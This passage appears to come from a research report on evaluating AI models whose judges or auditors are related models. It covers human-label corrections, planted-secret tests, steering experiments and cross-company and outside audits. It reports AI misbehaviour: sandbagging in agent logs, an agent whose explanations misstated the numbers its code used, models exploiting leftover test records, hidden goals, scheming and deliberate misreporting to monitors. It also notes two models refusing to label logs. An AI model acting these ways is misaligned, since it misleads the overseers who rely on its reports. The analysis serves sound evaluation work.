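Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, because false alarms multiply as detection improves. They think the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. An auditor with the rates above flags 80 of them and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 14% of its 575 flags are correct, but the overall share can still be recovered:

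true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

= (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

The calculation works only if both rates hold for the logs under review. If the auditor is lenient towards a related model and catches 40 of the 100 cases instead of 80, it flags 5.35% of the logs, and the formula gives 0.47%, less than half the true share. An error in the false-positive rate can distort the estimate as much. If the auditor still catches 80 cases but wrongly flags 6% of the clean logs, the estimate rises to 2.3%.

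The human labels are the reference point here, but a model's account of its own work can also mislead people. When peralice skimmed attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader at first seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the explanations differed from the ones the program used, slightly but enough to matter. Reviewers who label logs need to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

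An auditor from another company isn't always available. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

Hall and Thompson did not test whether a model is lenient towards others from its own company, but they have begun follow-up work on this. The labelled logs suit that work because people have already decided which ones contain misconduct. A fair test would compare the share of misconduct each auditor misses in logs from its own company's models with the share it misses in logs from other companies' models, so that general weakness isn't mistaken for favouritism. The o3 logs would be one place to start, since GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are relatives of o3, while Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from other companies.

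## Correcting a related judge with human labels

A judge that is too lenient towards its relatives can still be useful if people measure the leniency. They label a small random sample of the answers, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, and subtract the average difference from the judge's overall score. Chaganty and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for older automatic metrics. Statisticians now call it prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

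### The estimator and its variance

Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. The corrected score is

judge's average over all answers + average of (human − judge) over the labelled answers.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers, and people label 200 of them:

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 30 | 40 |
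| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge disagrees with people on 40 of the 200 answers. It is too generous on 30 and too harsh on 10, a net error of 20 answers, so its score is 10 percentage points too high. Correcting for this lowers the score from 80% to 70%. If the 200 answers were chosen at random, the corrected score is right on average whatever the judge's faults, including a preference for models from its own family.

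The correction removes the bias but adds little precision. With N judged answers and n labelled ones, the variance is about

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n.

Verdicts are easy to collect, so N is large and only the variance term that depends on n matters. The difference between the human label and the verdict is −1 on 15% of answers, +1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The 10,000 verdicts therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by only about a tenth.

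A tuned version does better by giving the judge less weight:

human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. If the judge approves 84% of the sample but 80% of the other answers, the sample probably contains better answers than usual, and the human average should come down a little. The best weight is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the judge's variance, with a small adjustment for n/N. Here the covariance is 0.65 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.09 and the judge's variance is 0.16, so λ is about 0.55. The variance per label falls to about 0.16, so the same precision needs roughly a quarter fewer labels. The 95% margin of error is ±5.6 points, compared with ±6.4 for the 200 labels alone.

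Another correction uses the judge's error rates, as in the estimate of how many audit logs contain sandbagging. In the example, the judge approves 93% of the answers that people approve and 50% of those they reject. Solving for the true score gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.93 − 0.50) = 70% again, but dividing by 0.43 magnifies every error in the estimated rates. With the same 200 labels, the standard error is 5.8 points, which is worse than the 3.2 points from using the labels without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned correction is more precise than this method in large samples. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is as precise as any such method can be.

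Error rates are still useful when the labels come from another dataset, as might be the case with METR's labelled logs, provided the rates also hold for the data being evaluated. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes error rates in its estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output.

None of these methods works well with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can do worse in that case than ordinary statistics on the labels alone. The paper's software, evalstats, requires at least 15 labels before it reports judge-based results. That is a bare minimum, since 15 labels would leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way in the example above.

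### A limit on what the judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no such method can save more than half of the labels under these conditions:

- The true score and the judge's verdict are both yes or no.
- People label a random sample, and the other verdicts are on questions drawn at random from the same source.
- The estimate is right on average and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
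- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the subject model succeeds.

The last condition describes evaluation at the frontier, where a new model is better than the older models available to judge it. The condition is a fair comparison of the two models' abilities only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the subject gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts estimate the subject's accuracy as precisely as 180 human labels alone. In the worst case, the judge approves all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers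 are right.

A close relative tends towards the worst case. In the approval calculation at the start, subject and judge each got 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and only the correlation between their errors varied. The correction repairs the score every time, but the judge becomes less useful as the correlation rises:

| Error correlation | Judge's uncorrected score for the subject | Corrected score | What 100 human labels are worth with the judge's help |
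|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 136 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 80% | 112 |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100 |

Dorner and colleagues derive the formula behind these values. Adding the judge makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores.

They also consider a subject that improves on the judge without making any new mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the subject gets only 100 of those wrong. The judge approves the 800 answers that both get right and the 100 that both get wrong, and rejects the other 100, all of which are correct. A better subject that makes only 50 of the judge's mistakes scores 850 instead of 900, so without correction the judge ranks it lower. The judge can raise the value of the human labels by at most 12.5%. A developer's newest model, judged by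 its predecessor, could come close to this case if it fixes old errors and adds few new ones.

In practice, the judge usually saved fewer labels than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Having the judge give a probability instead of a verdict increased the gain, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The gain also rarely exceeded a factor of two when each of MMLU's 57 subjects was treated separately. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, it did so in only six subjects.

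The example with 200 labels doesn't meet the theorem's last condition, because the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and the subject scores only 70%. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the subject, with ε no greater than 1, the limit on the gain is a factor of 2/ε. In the example, the limit is 2 / (20/30) = 3, but the tuned correction gains only a factor of 1.3.

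Larger savings in human labels are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Otherwise, a developer with a new model still needs about as many labels as before, but correcting the judge with them keeps its favouritism from distorting the result.

### High agreement with a biased judge

Developers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that this figure only loosely limits how biased the judge's scores can be. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time, as judges did on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If the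 model being judged is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time. That judge gets only 50% when its accuracy on good answers is averaged with its accuracy on bad ones.

A judge's high overall agreement with human labels can hide a preference for its relatives when most comparisons are easy. Suppose people check a judge on 1,000 comparisons between its relative and a competitor. In 900 of them, one answer is clearly better, and the judge is right 98% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the two models. In the other 100, the answers are close, and the judge wrongly prefers its relative in 40. Overall agreement is 94%, but the relative's win rate is 4 points too high. As capable models improve, more comparisons between them will be close, so an unchanged judge could become more biased in practice.

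Pooling labels from different models can also hide the judge's bias toward its relative. If the judge overrates its relative by 10 points and a competitor by 2, a correction based on labels from both subtracts 6 points from each. The average is then right, but the relative still has an unfair lead of 8 points. Each model therefore needs its own labelled sample, so comparisons require more human labels. With 200 labels for each of two models like the one in the example, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 8 points.

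A judge can rank systems as people do and still disagree with them about individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which automatic metrics ranked the systems exactly as people did, but their correlation with people's individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. They also warn that researchers often validate judges on systems that were state of the art when the test collection was built. That validation may not hold for later systems, which are more likely to contain a relative of the judge.

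A judge that chooses the best of several answers to one prompt needs a separate check. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 such prompts in which overall agreement greatly overstated the judge's usefulness, because much of it came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Low agreement can be harmless if the judge's errors don't depend on the model under test. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly, whereas Llama-3-70B, which was right 79% of the time, got the order of the top ten badly wrong.

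### Labels that can serve as an anchor

The correction assumes that people label a random sample of answers. Reviewing only the answers the judge rejects, a common shortcut, breaks this assumption. In the example, people would approve 10 of the 40 rejected answers in the sample, so the judge would appear too harsh by 25 points, and the "corrected" score would be 80% + 25% = 105%. Developers can still use the judge's verdicts to guide the sampling if they account for it. They could label 100 random approvals and 100 random rejections, then weight each group's result by its share of all answers. The expected score is 0.80 × 81.25% + 0.20 × 25% = 70%, as before.

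Labellers should not know which model wrote the answer, because their own preferences among models may affect their labels. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because they may trust it without checking, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. Suppose labellers in the example adopt the judge's verdict in a third of the cases where they would have disagreed. The measured bias falls from 10 points to 6.7, and the corrected score rises to 73.3%. Agreement also rises, from 80% to 87%, so the judge looks more trustworthy only because the labels are less independent. A labeller who asks a chatbot for help can cause the same problem if the chatbot shares the judge's errors.

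Studies can also use model-made labels more openly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the paper's agreement figures therefore measure agreement between models, as the paper acknowledges. All the agents and judges came from one model family, so the results can't show whether a fault is specific to that family or common to language-model judges in general.

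Developers also need to report how often people agree with each other. If labellers mislabel 10% of answers at random, a true score of 70% becomes 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66% in the human labels, and the corrected score will estimate 66% instead of 70%. Dropping the answers on which people disagree, as the four-family study did, skews the sample toward easier ones.

Noise in the labels can also look like an error that all the judges share. If a label is too low by chance, every judge's score for that answer looks too high. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each judge's error against two anchors whose own errors are independent, so that the anchors' noise averages out when the two sets of measured errors are compared. They recommend anchors of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two closely related language models may make the same mistakes.

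Independent human labels don't help correct a judge's bias if the labelers share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped on one dataset where the human labels were unrelated to length. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people's scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction made it harder to find the best summaries. The labels can't show whether people were rewarding useful detail, which would justify the judge's preference, or length itself, which would mean they shared its bias.

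This problem is worse when people can't judge the work. A labeller who can't follow a proof may approve it because it sounds confident, and a judge with the same weakness will agree. The measured bias is then close to zero, even though both are wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) object in *JudgeBench* that most tests of judges measure alignment with human preferences, while models' increasingly sophisticated answers need stronger judges. Dorner and colleagues' limit on weak judges also applies to human labellers, including crowd workers, if they are less accurate than the model they assess.

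Expert labels are a better basis for correcting a judge, but new ones are hard to get. *EuroExec* (2026) compares language models with experts on business decisions, and acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder as the researchers lose access to the original experts. Because a judge's bias varies from one model to the next, old labels can't simply replace new ones.

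### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks avoid these problems because a program can check the result. Unit tests run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. Neither has a learned preference for a particular style. If it is practical to check every answer this way, researchers also don't need a human-labeled sample to correct a judge's scores.

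A program checks only the condition that someone wrote down. A patch can pass its tests while containing a security flaw that no test covers. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. If a model wrote the tests or translated the theorem and misunderstood what was intended, a wrong answer can still pass the check.

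Programs that grade answers can also reject good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. In another test, Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

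These errors can favour one model over another even though they don't come from a related model's judgement. METR found tasks in its own benchmark that instructed models to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, were penalised relative to models that ignored them. Models can also exploit a check. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading records of earlier attempts that should have been deleted from the test environment.

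A judge's bias on checkable tasks may not match its bias on other tasks. For example, GPT-5 was far more lenient towards its own work on code than on health advice, so a correction based on unit tests would work poorly for its scores on medical conversations. Correcting those scores requires labels from people who know medicine.

### What laboratories advise

Anthropic recommends code-based grading where possible, model graders where necessary, and human graders for additional validation. Its developer documentation calls code-based grading "by far the best" method for tasks that allow it, but notes that many don't. For model graders, *Demystifying evals* recommends calibrating them closely against human experts, using a separate judge for each quality, and letting judges answer "Unknown". It adds that once a system is robust, occasional human review is enough. Occasional review may be enough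 to spot a broken grader, but the judge's bias can change with each new subject model, so comparisons between models still need fresh human labels.

The UK's AI Security Institute expects automated graders to agree more with human experts as models get better at reasoning. It still sees a need to describe clearly what counts as a correct answer. It typically has people or AI systems attempt its questions in two or three rounds, and revises the questions and marking guidance after each round.

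Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, includes "Circular AI-as-judge" in its list of common faults. This is when a model grades itself or its relatives. Anthropic asks researchers to calibrate graders on expert labels, report how well the two agree, read a sample of transcripts and consider using a different model as the scorer. It also criticises evaluations that don't report how well human raters agree with each other. These requirements are sound, but a grader could meet them with high overall agreement and still favour one model family. Reporting the human score minus the judge's score separately for each tested model would show whether it does.

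In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's account of its safeguards says that its own models grade Claude's responses on topics such as self-harm, an arrangement that its grant guidance lists as a fault. Human review serves as an additional check. If reviewers label a random sample without seeing the grades, Anthropic can use their labels to correct the score. If they review only the responses that the grader marked as harmful, they will find its false alarms but none of the harmful responses it approved.

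## Tests that do not rest on a related model's opinion

Human labels help only where people can recognise a right answer. Nobody can look at an activation and see what it represents, or read a model's transcripts and be sure that the model has no hidden goal. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving a model a known representation or goal, so that they have a right answer to test against.

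### Planted secrets

In a planted-fact test, researchers train a secret or a hidden goal into a model and see whether an explainer or auditor finds it. One example is the audit of Haiku 3.5, which had a planted objective. A Claude model graded the audit's reports, but a program can check the answer when the secret is a single word.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes such a test on four activation oracles, the fine-tuned copies that answer questions about a subject's activations. The subjects were two Qwen and two Gemma models. Each had 20 versions, and each version had learned to hint at one word without writing it. The researchers combined the 20 words with 100 prompts for the subject, such as "Hint me", and three ways of asking the oracle for the word, which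 gave 6,000 samples for each oracle and method of answering.

The oracle and the subject share all their weights except the small sets added in fine-tuning, but this can't bias the scoring, because a program compares the oracle's word with the secret. The oracle received only the subject's activations, not its text. Without the activations, its input would be identical for all 20 versions, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

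| Subject model | Oracle writes its answer freely | Oracle scores a list of the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

To see why the list helps, suppose the oracle gives "secret", which is not on the list, a probability of 30%, the true answer "blue" 10%, and the other 19 listed words 5% between them. Its free answer would be "secret", but if only the listed words count, "blue" gets 0.10 / 0.15 = 67%. Almost all the wrong free answers in the study named none of the 20 words, and scoring the list gave the right word in a third to a half of those samples. A useless written answer therefore doesn't show that the oracle extracted nothing from the activations.

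An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list of candidate words. The method also returns one of the 20 words every time, even if the model's secret isn't among them or the model has no secret. All 6,000 samples had a secret on the list, so these scores don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm. Running the method on unaltered models would measure that rate.

Torrielli and colleagues also looked for a way to tell the oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores, on average, when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. At the default setting, a right answer had higher agreement than a wrong one 72% to 89% of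 the time, depending on the oracle.

An oracle's rate of agreement with itself measures consistency, and it can greatly overstate or understate accuracy. The researchers corrected for this using a few planted secret words, for which they knew the right answers. They adjusted the randomness of the oracle's answers until its average agreement on these words matched its accuracy on them. Five known words were enough to make the agreement rate a reasonable estimate of the probability that the oracle was right about the other words.

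### From planted secrets to natural ones

The main doubt about planted-fact tests is whether success on them carries over to goals that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant a secret by training the model on little else, and Minder and colleagues, cited by Torrielli and colleagues, showed that such narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave fainter traces. The prompts also make these tests easier, since "Hint me" leads the subject model to represent its secret, and an auditor wouldn't know which prompts bring out an unknown goal.

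Results don't even carry over reliably from one planted fact to another. In the secret-word study, accuracy differed about tenfold between the easiest and hardest words. In earlier tests, oracles were almost always right on a task about gender but seldom right on PersonaQA, a set of questions about invented people. The number of secrets therefore matters more than the number of samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, an average over 20 words has a standard error of 0.30 / √20, or about 7 points. Treating the 6,000 samples as independent would give a standard error of less than one point.

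Known answers also let researchers choose good settings. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues picked the layer that gave the highest accuracy on the task. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at a layer halfway through the network and 41% at one three-quarters of the way through. The best depth differed between models, so an auditor who tuned an oracle on one model's planted secrets could easily read the wrong layer of another.

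More varied tests would help. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, not just hidden words. But tests on safety tasks have been discouraging so far. Jakkli and colleagues, whose work the secret-word study follows up, found that about half of an oracle's free-form answers were too generic to check.

In one encouraging case, the tool also found a problem that nobody had planted: descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples. On balance, a planted-fact test is better for ruling tools out than for approving them. A tool that misses a heavily trained secret is unlikely to find a faint one, but finding the heavily trained secret doesn't show that it can find a faint one.

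### Changing a state and counting what happens

Researchers can test what an explanation implies even when nobody knows the answer in advance. In the steering experiment with odd and even numbers, for example, a program can check whether a number is even, so no model had to judge whether the explanation sounded right. Barez and colleagues describe growing calls for this standard, which requires claims about a network's internals to be reproducible and open to refutation.

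A careful test has four steps:

1. Write down which behaviour should change, and in which direction, before running anything.
2. Remove the state that the explanation names, or add it where it was absent.
3. Count the behaviour with a program.
4. Repeat the test with a change of the same size in a random direction.

The comparison with a random direction is necessary because any large disturbance can alter a model's behaviour. Suppose a model makes false statements in 10% of its answers. Adding a direction labelled "deception" raises this to 40%, but adding a random direction of the same length raises it to 35%. Since the random direction produces 25 of the 30 extra percentage points, only the other 5 are evidence for the label.

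A state is necessary for a behaviour if removing the state makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient in the setting tested if adding it produces the behaviour. If the behaviour persists after removal, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may compute the same thing in two places and need only one of them.

An effect can also be real while its label is misleading, as "lack" was for Gemma's short answers. In the invented deception example, the direction might really represent fiction. Removing it would make the model's answers more accurate under either label, so researchers need tests on which the two labels predict different results:

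| Request | If the direction represents deception | If it represents fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question where lying pays | Removal makes answers more accurate | Removal makes answers more accurate |
| Write a bedtime story | Removal changes little | Removal makes the story dry and factual |
| Write an advert that is true but misleading | Removal makes it less misleading | Removal changes little |

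Only the last two rows distinguish the labels. A related model that suggested "deception" may not also suggest "fiction", so people or an unrelated model should propose the rival labels. A program can count false answers in the first row if the questions have known answers, but it can't easily be used to judge whether a story is dry or an advert misleading. For those rows, the researchers need human readers who don't know which version of the model wrote the text.

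### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

In a prediction test, someone uses the explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and a program compares the predictions with the model's actual behaviour. The test does not involve the model's internals. The score needs to be compared with a baseline from predictions made without the explanation, as in the test by Mayne and colleagues, because many behaviours are easy to guess.

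An explanation can predict well without describing the cause. Yuan and colleagues, cited by Torrielli and colleagues, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The activations contained a clear signal of coming errors, but Yuan and colleagues describe it as "diagnostic, not causal". An auditor can use such a signal as a warning, but changing that part of the network would probably not prevent the errors.

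Prediction tests are weakest on rare behaviour, which is often what auditors care about most. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, an explanation that implies it never misbehaves is right on 99.9% of prompts. A test with 300 random prompts has only a 26% chance of including any misbehaviour. Researchers therefore have to collect prompts that are likely to cause misbehaviour, but if a related model writes them, the test again has that model's blind spots.

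Counting a behaviour with a program also stops working when the behaviour is hard to define. When OpenAI tested Claude, it found that whether a model "refuses a harmful request" is not a simple yes-or-no fact.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside those for its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

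| OpenAI's tests | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when the user's conflict with them | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts, without web access | Claude declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but invented more |
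| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic in turn tested OpenAI's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI found some of Anthropic's scenarios useful because they covered subjects outside its usual tests, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". Such an exchange can therefore reveal faults that neither a developer nor a model from its own family would have tested for.

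But an evaluator from another company introduces errors of its own. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI disguised 60 harmful questions in about 20 ways each and had an automatic grader score the answers. People who reviewed a large selection of the apparent failures concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's two reasoning models. The grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Claude.

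In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away disabled and elderly tenants without breaking anti-discrimination laws. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, which the grader counted as a failure. A grader developed on one company's style of refusal could easily make this mistake about another company's, although OpenAI doesn't give this as the cause. The effect on the scores resembles family preference, but it can occur even if the grader doesn't favor related models.

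The choice of metric made such errors matter more. OpenAI's main score covers only the tenth of jailbreak attempts that the grader ranks as most harmful. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,200 attempts and the grader wrongly marks 40 more as failures, spread across the questions. The average score over all attempts falls only from 98% to 95%. In the worst tenth (120 attempts), it falls from 83% to 50%, because all the wrongly marked answers end up there.

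Another flaw favoured Claude. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI then replayed these to Claude word for word. OpenAI says it expected Claude to do well on these conversations for this reason. If two equally robust models each fail on 10% of attacks, independently, and the test contains only attacks that defeated the first, then the first fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time. The real bias was smaller, since o3 also did well. A fair comparison would include attacks developed with equal effort against each company's models.

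Counts also needed interpretation. Claude resisted some harmful requests in little-used languages, apparently because it didn't understand them. All the models were marked as failing when they broke an instruction to speak in verse so they could help someone whose friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise, partly because each company knows its own models far better than the other's.

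In later simulations, from summer 2026, Anthropic looked for serious misconduct by AI agents in models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Running the same scenarios on every model makes comparison easier. But unlike in an exchange, Anthropic chose the scenarios for both its own models and its competitors', so any blind spot in that choice affects the whole comparison.

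### An outside team inside the company

An outside organisation can remove a conflict of interest that an exchange between competitors leaves in place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, and should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, so that they are independent.

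EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one.

METR published two results of an in-depth look at Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside review can therefore lead to published disagreement with the company.

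However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it described the important gaps. The assessment also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could show how much the conclusions depend on who interprets the evidence.

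Critics doubt that METR is independent at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, is too closely tied to Anthropic, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside. The published disagreement is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, but it doesn't answer the point about power, since Anthropic could end METR's access.

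Evaluators can have institutional independence, which depends on who pays them and who can stop them from publishing, without having independent models to read the evidence, and vice versa. METR's investigators at OpenAI were outsiders, but they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. If the team at Anthropic has Claude read Claude's transcripts, its evaluation will also be partly circular.

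Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 serious incidents, and the developer's model misses 30 of them because it classifies the behaviour as acceptable. An outside team that reviews every flag honestly will find at most 70. Reading 1,000 random transcripts won't fix this, because they would contain 0.03 missed incidents on average. If a second model also misses 30% and its errors are independent of the first's, both models would miss 9 incidents. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both would miss about 20. Even a fairly similar second model would then catch about ten incidents that the outside team could not have found by reviewing the first model's flags, however honestly it did so.

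METR may be well placed to arrange for one company's model to read another's transcripts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies would have to agree to let their competitors' systems process confidential material.

### Matching checks to errors

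The remaining danger is that a model misreports on purpose. Researchers can plant a secret in a model to test whether a tool can uncover what the model conceals, but a model might be honest in tests and lie elsewhere. Counting a model's actions avoids relying on its own account of them, but a model that recognises the test can change its actions too. The table covers misreporting by models, but an outside team also guards against misreporting by the company, within the limits of the team's access and right to publish.

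| Check | Self-preference | Shared errors | Confabulation | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fact with an exact answer | Removes it | Exposes them for similar facts | Exposes it for similar facts | Exposes it only if the model also lies in tests |
| Changed internal state, with behaviour counted by a program | Removes it | Removes them from the scoring, but a misleading label can survive | Exposes claims that imply the wrong effect | Exposes some false reports, unless the model recognises the test |
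| Prediction on new inputs, scored by a program | Removes it | Removes them from the scoring | Misses false reasons that predict well | Exposes some false reports, unless the model recognises the test |
| Judge from another company | Removes it for the subject's family, but may add other biases | Reduces them, often only slightly | Exposes claims that the text contradicts | Removes collusion between relatives, but the subject can still mislead the judge |
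| Outside team using the developer's model | Leaves it | Leaves them, except where people check the evidence | Leaves it, except where people check the evidence | Leaves it, except where people check the evidence |
| Blind human labels on a random sample | Removes it | Removes those that people don't share | Exposes it in claims that people can check | Exposes lies that people can detect |
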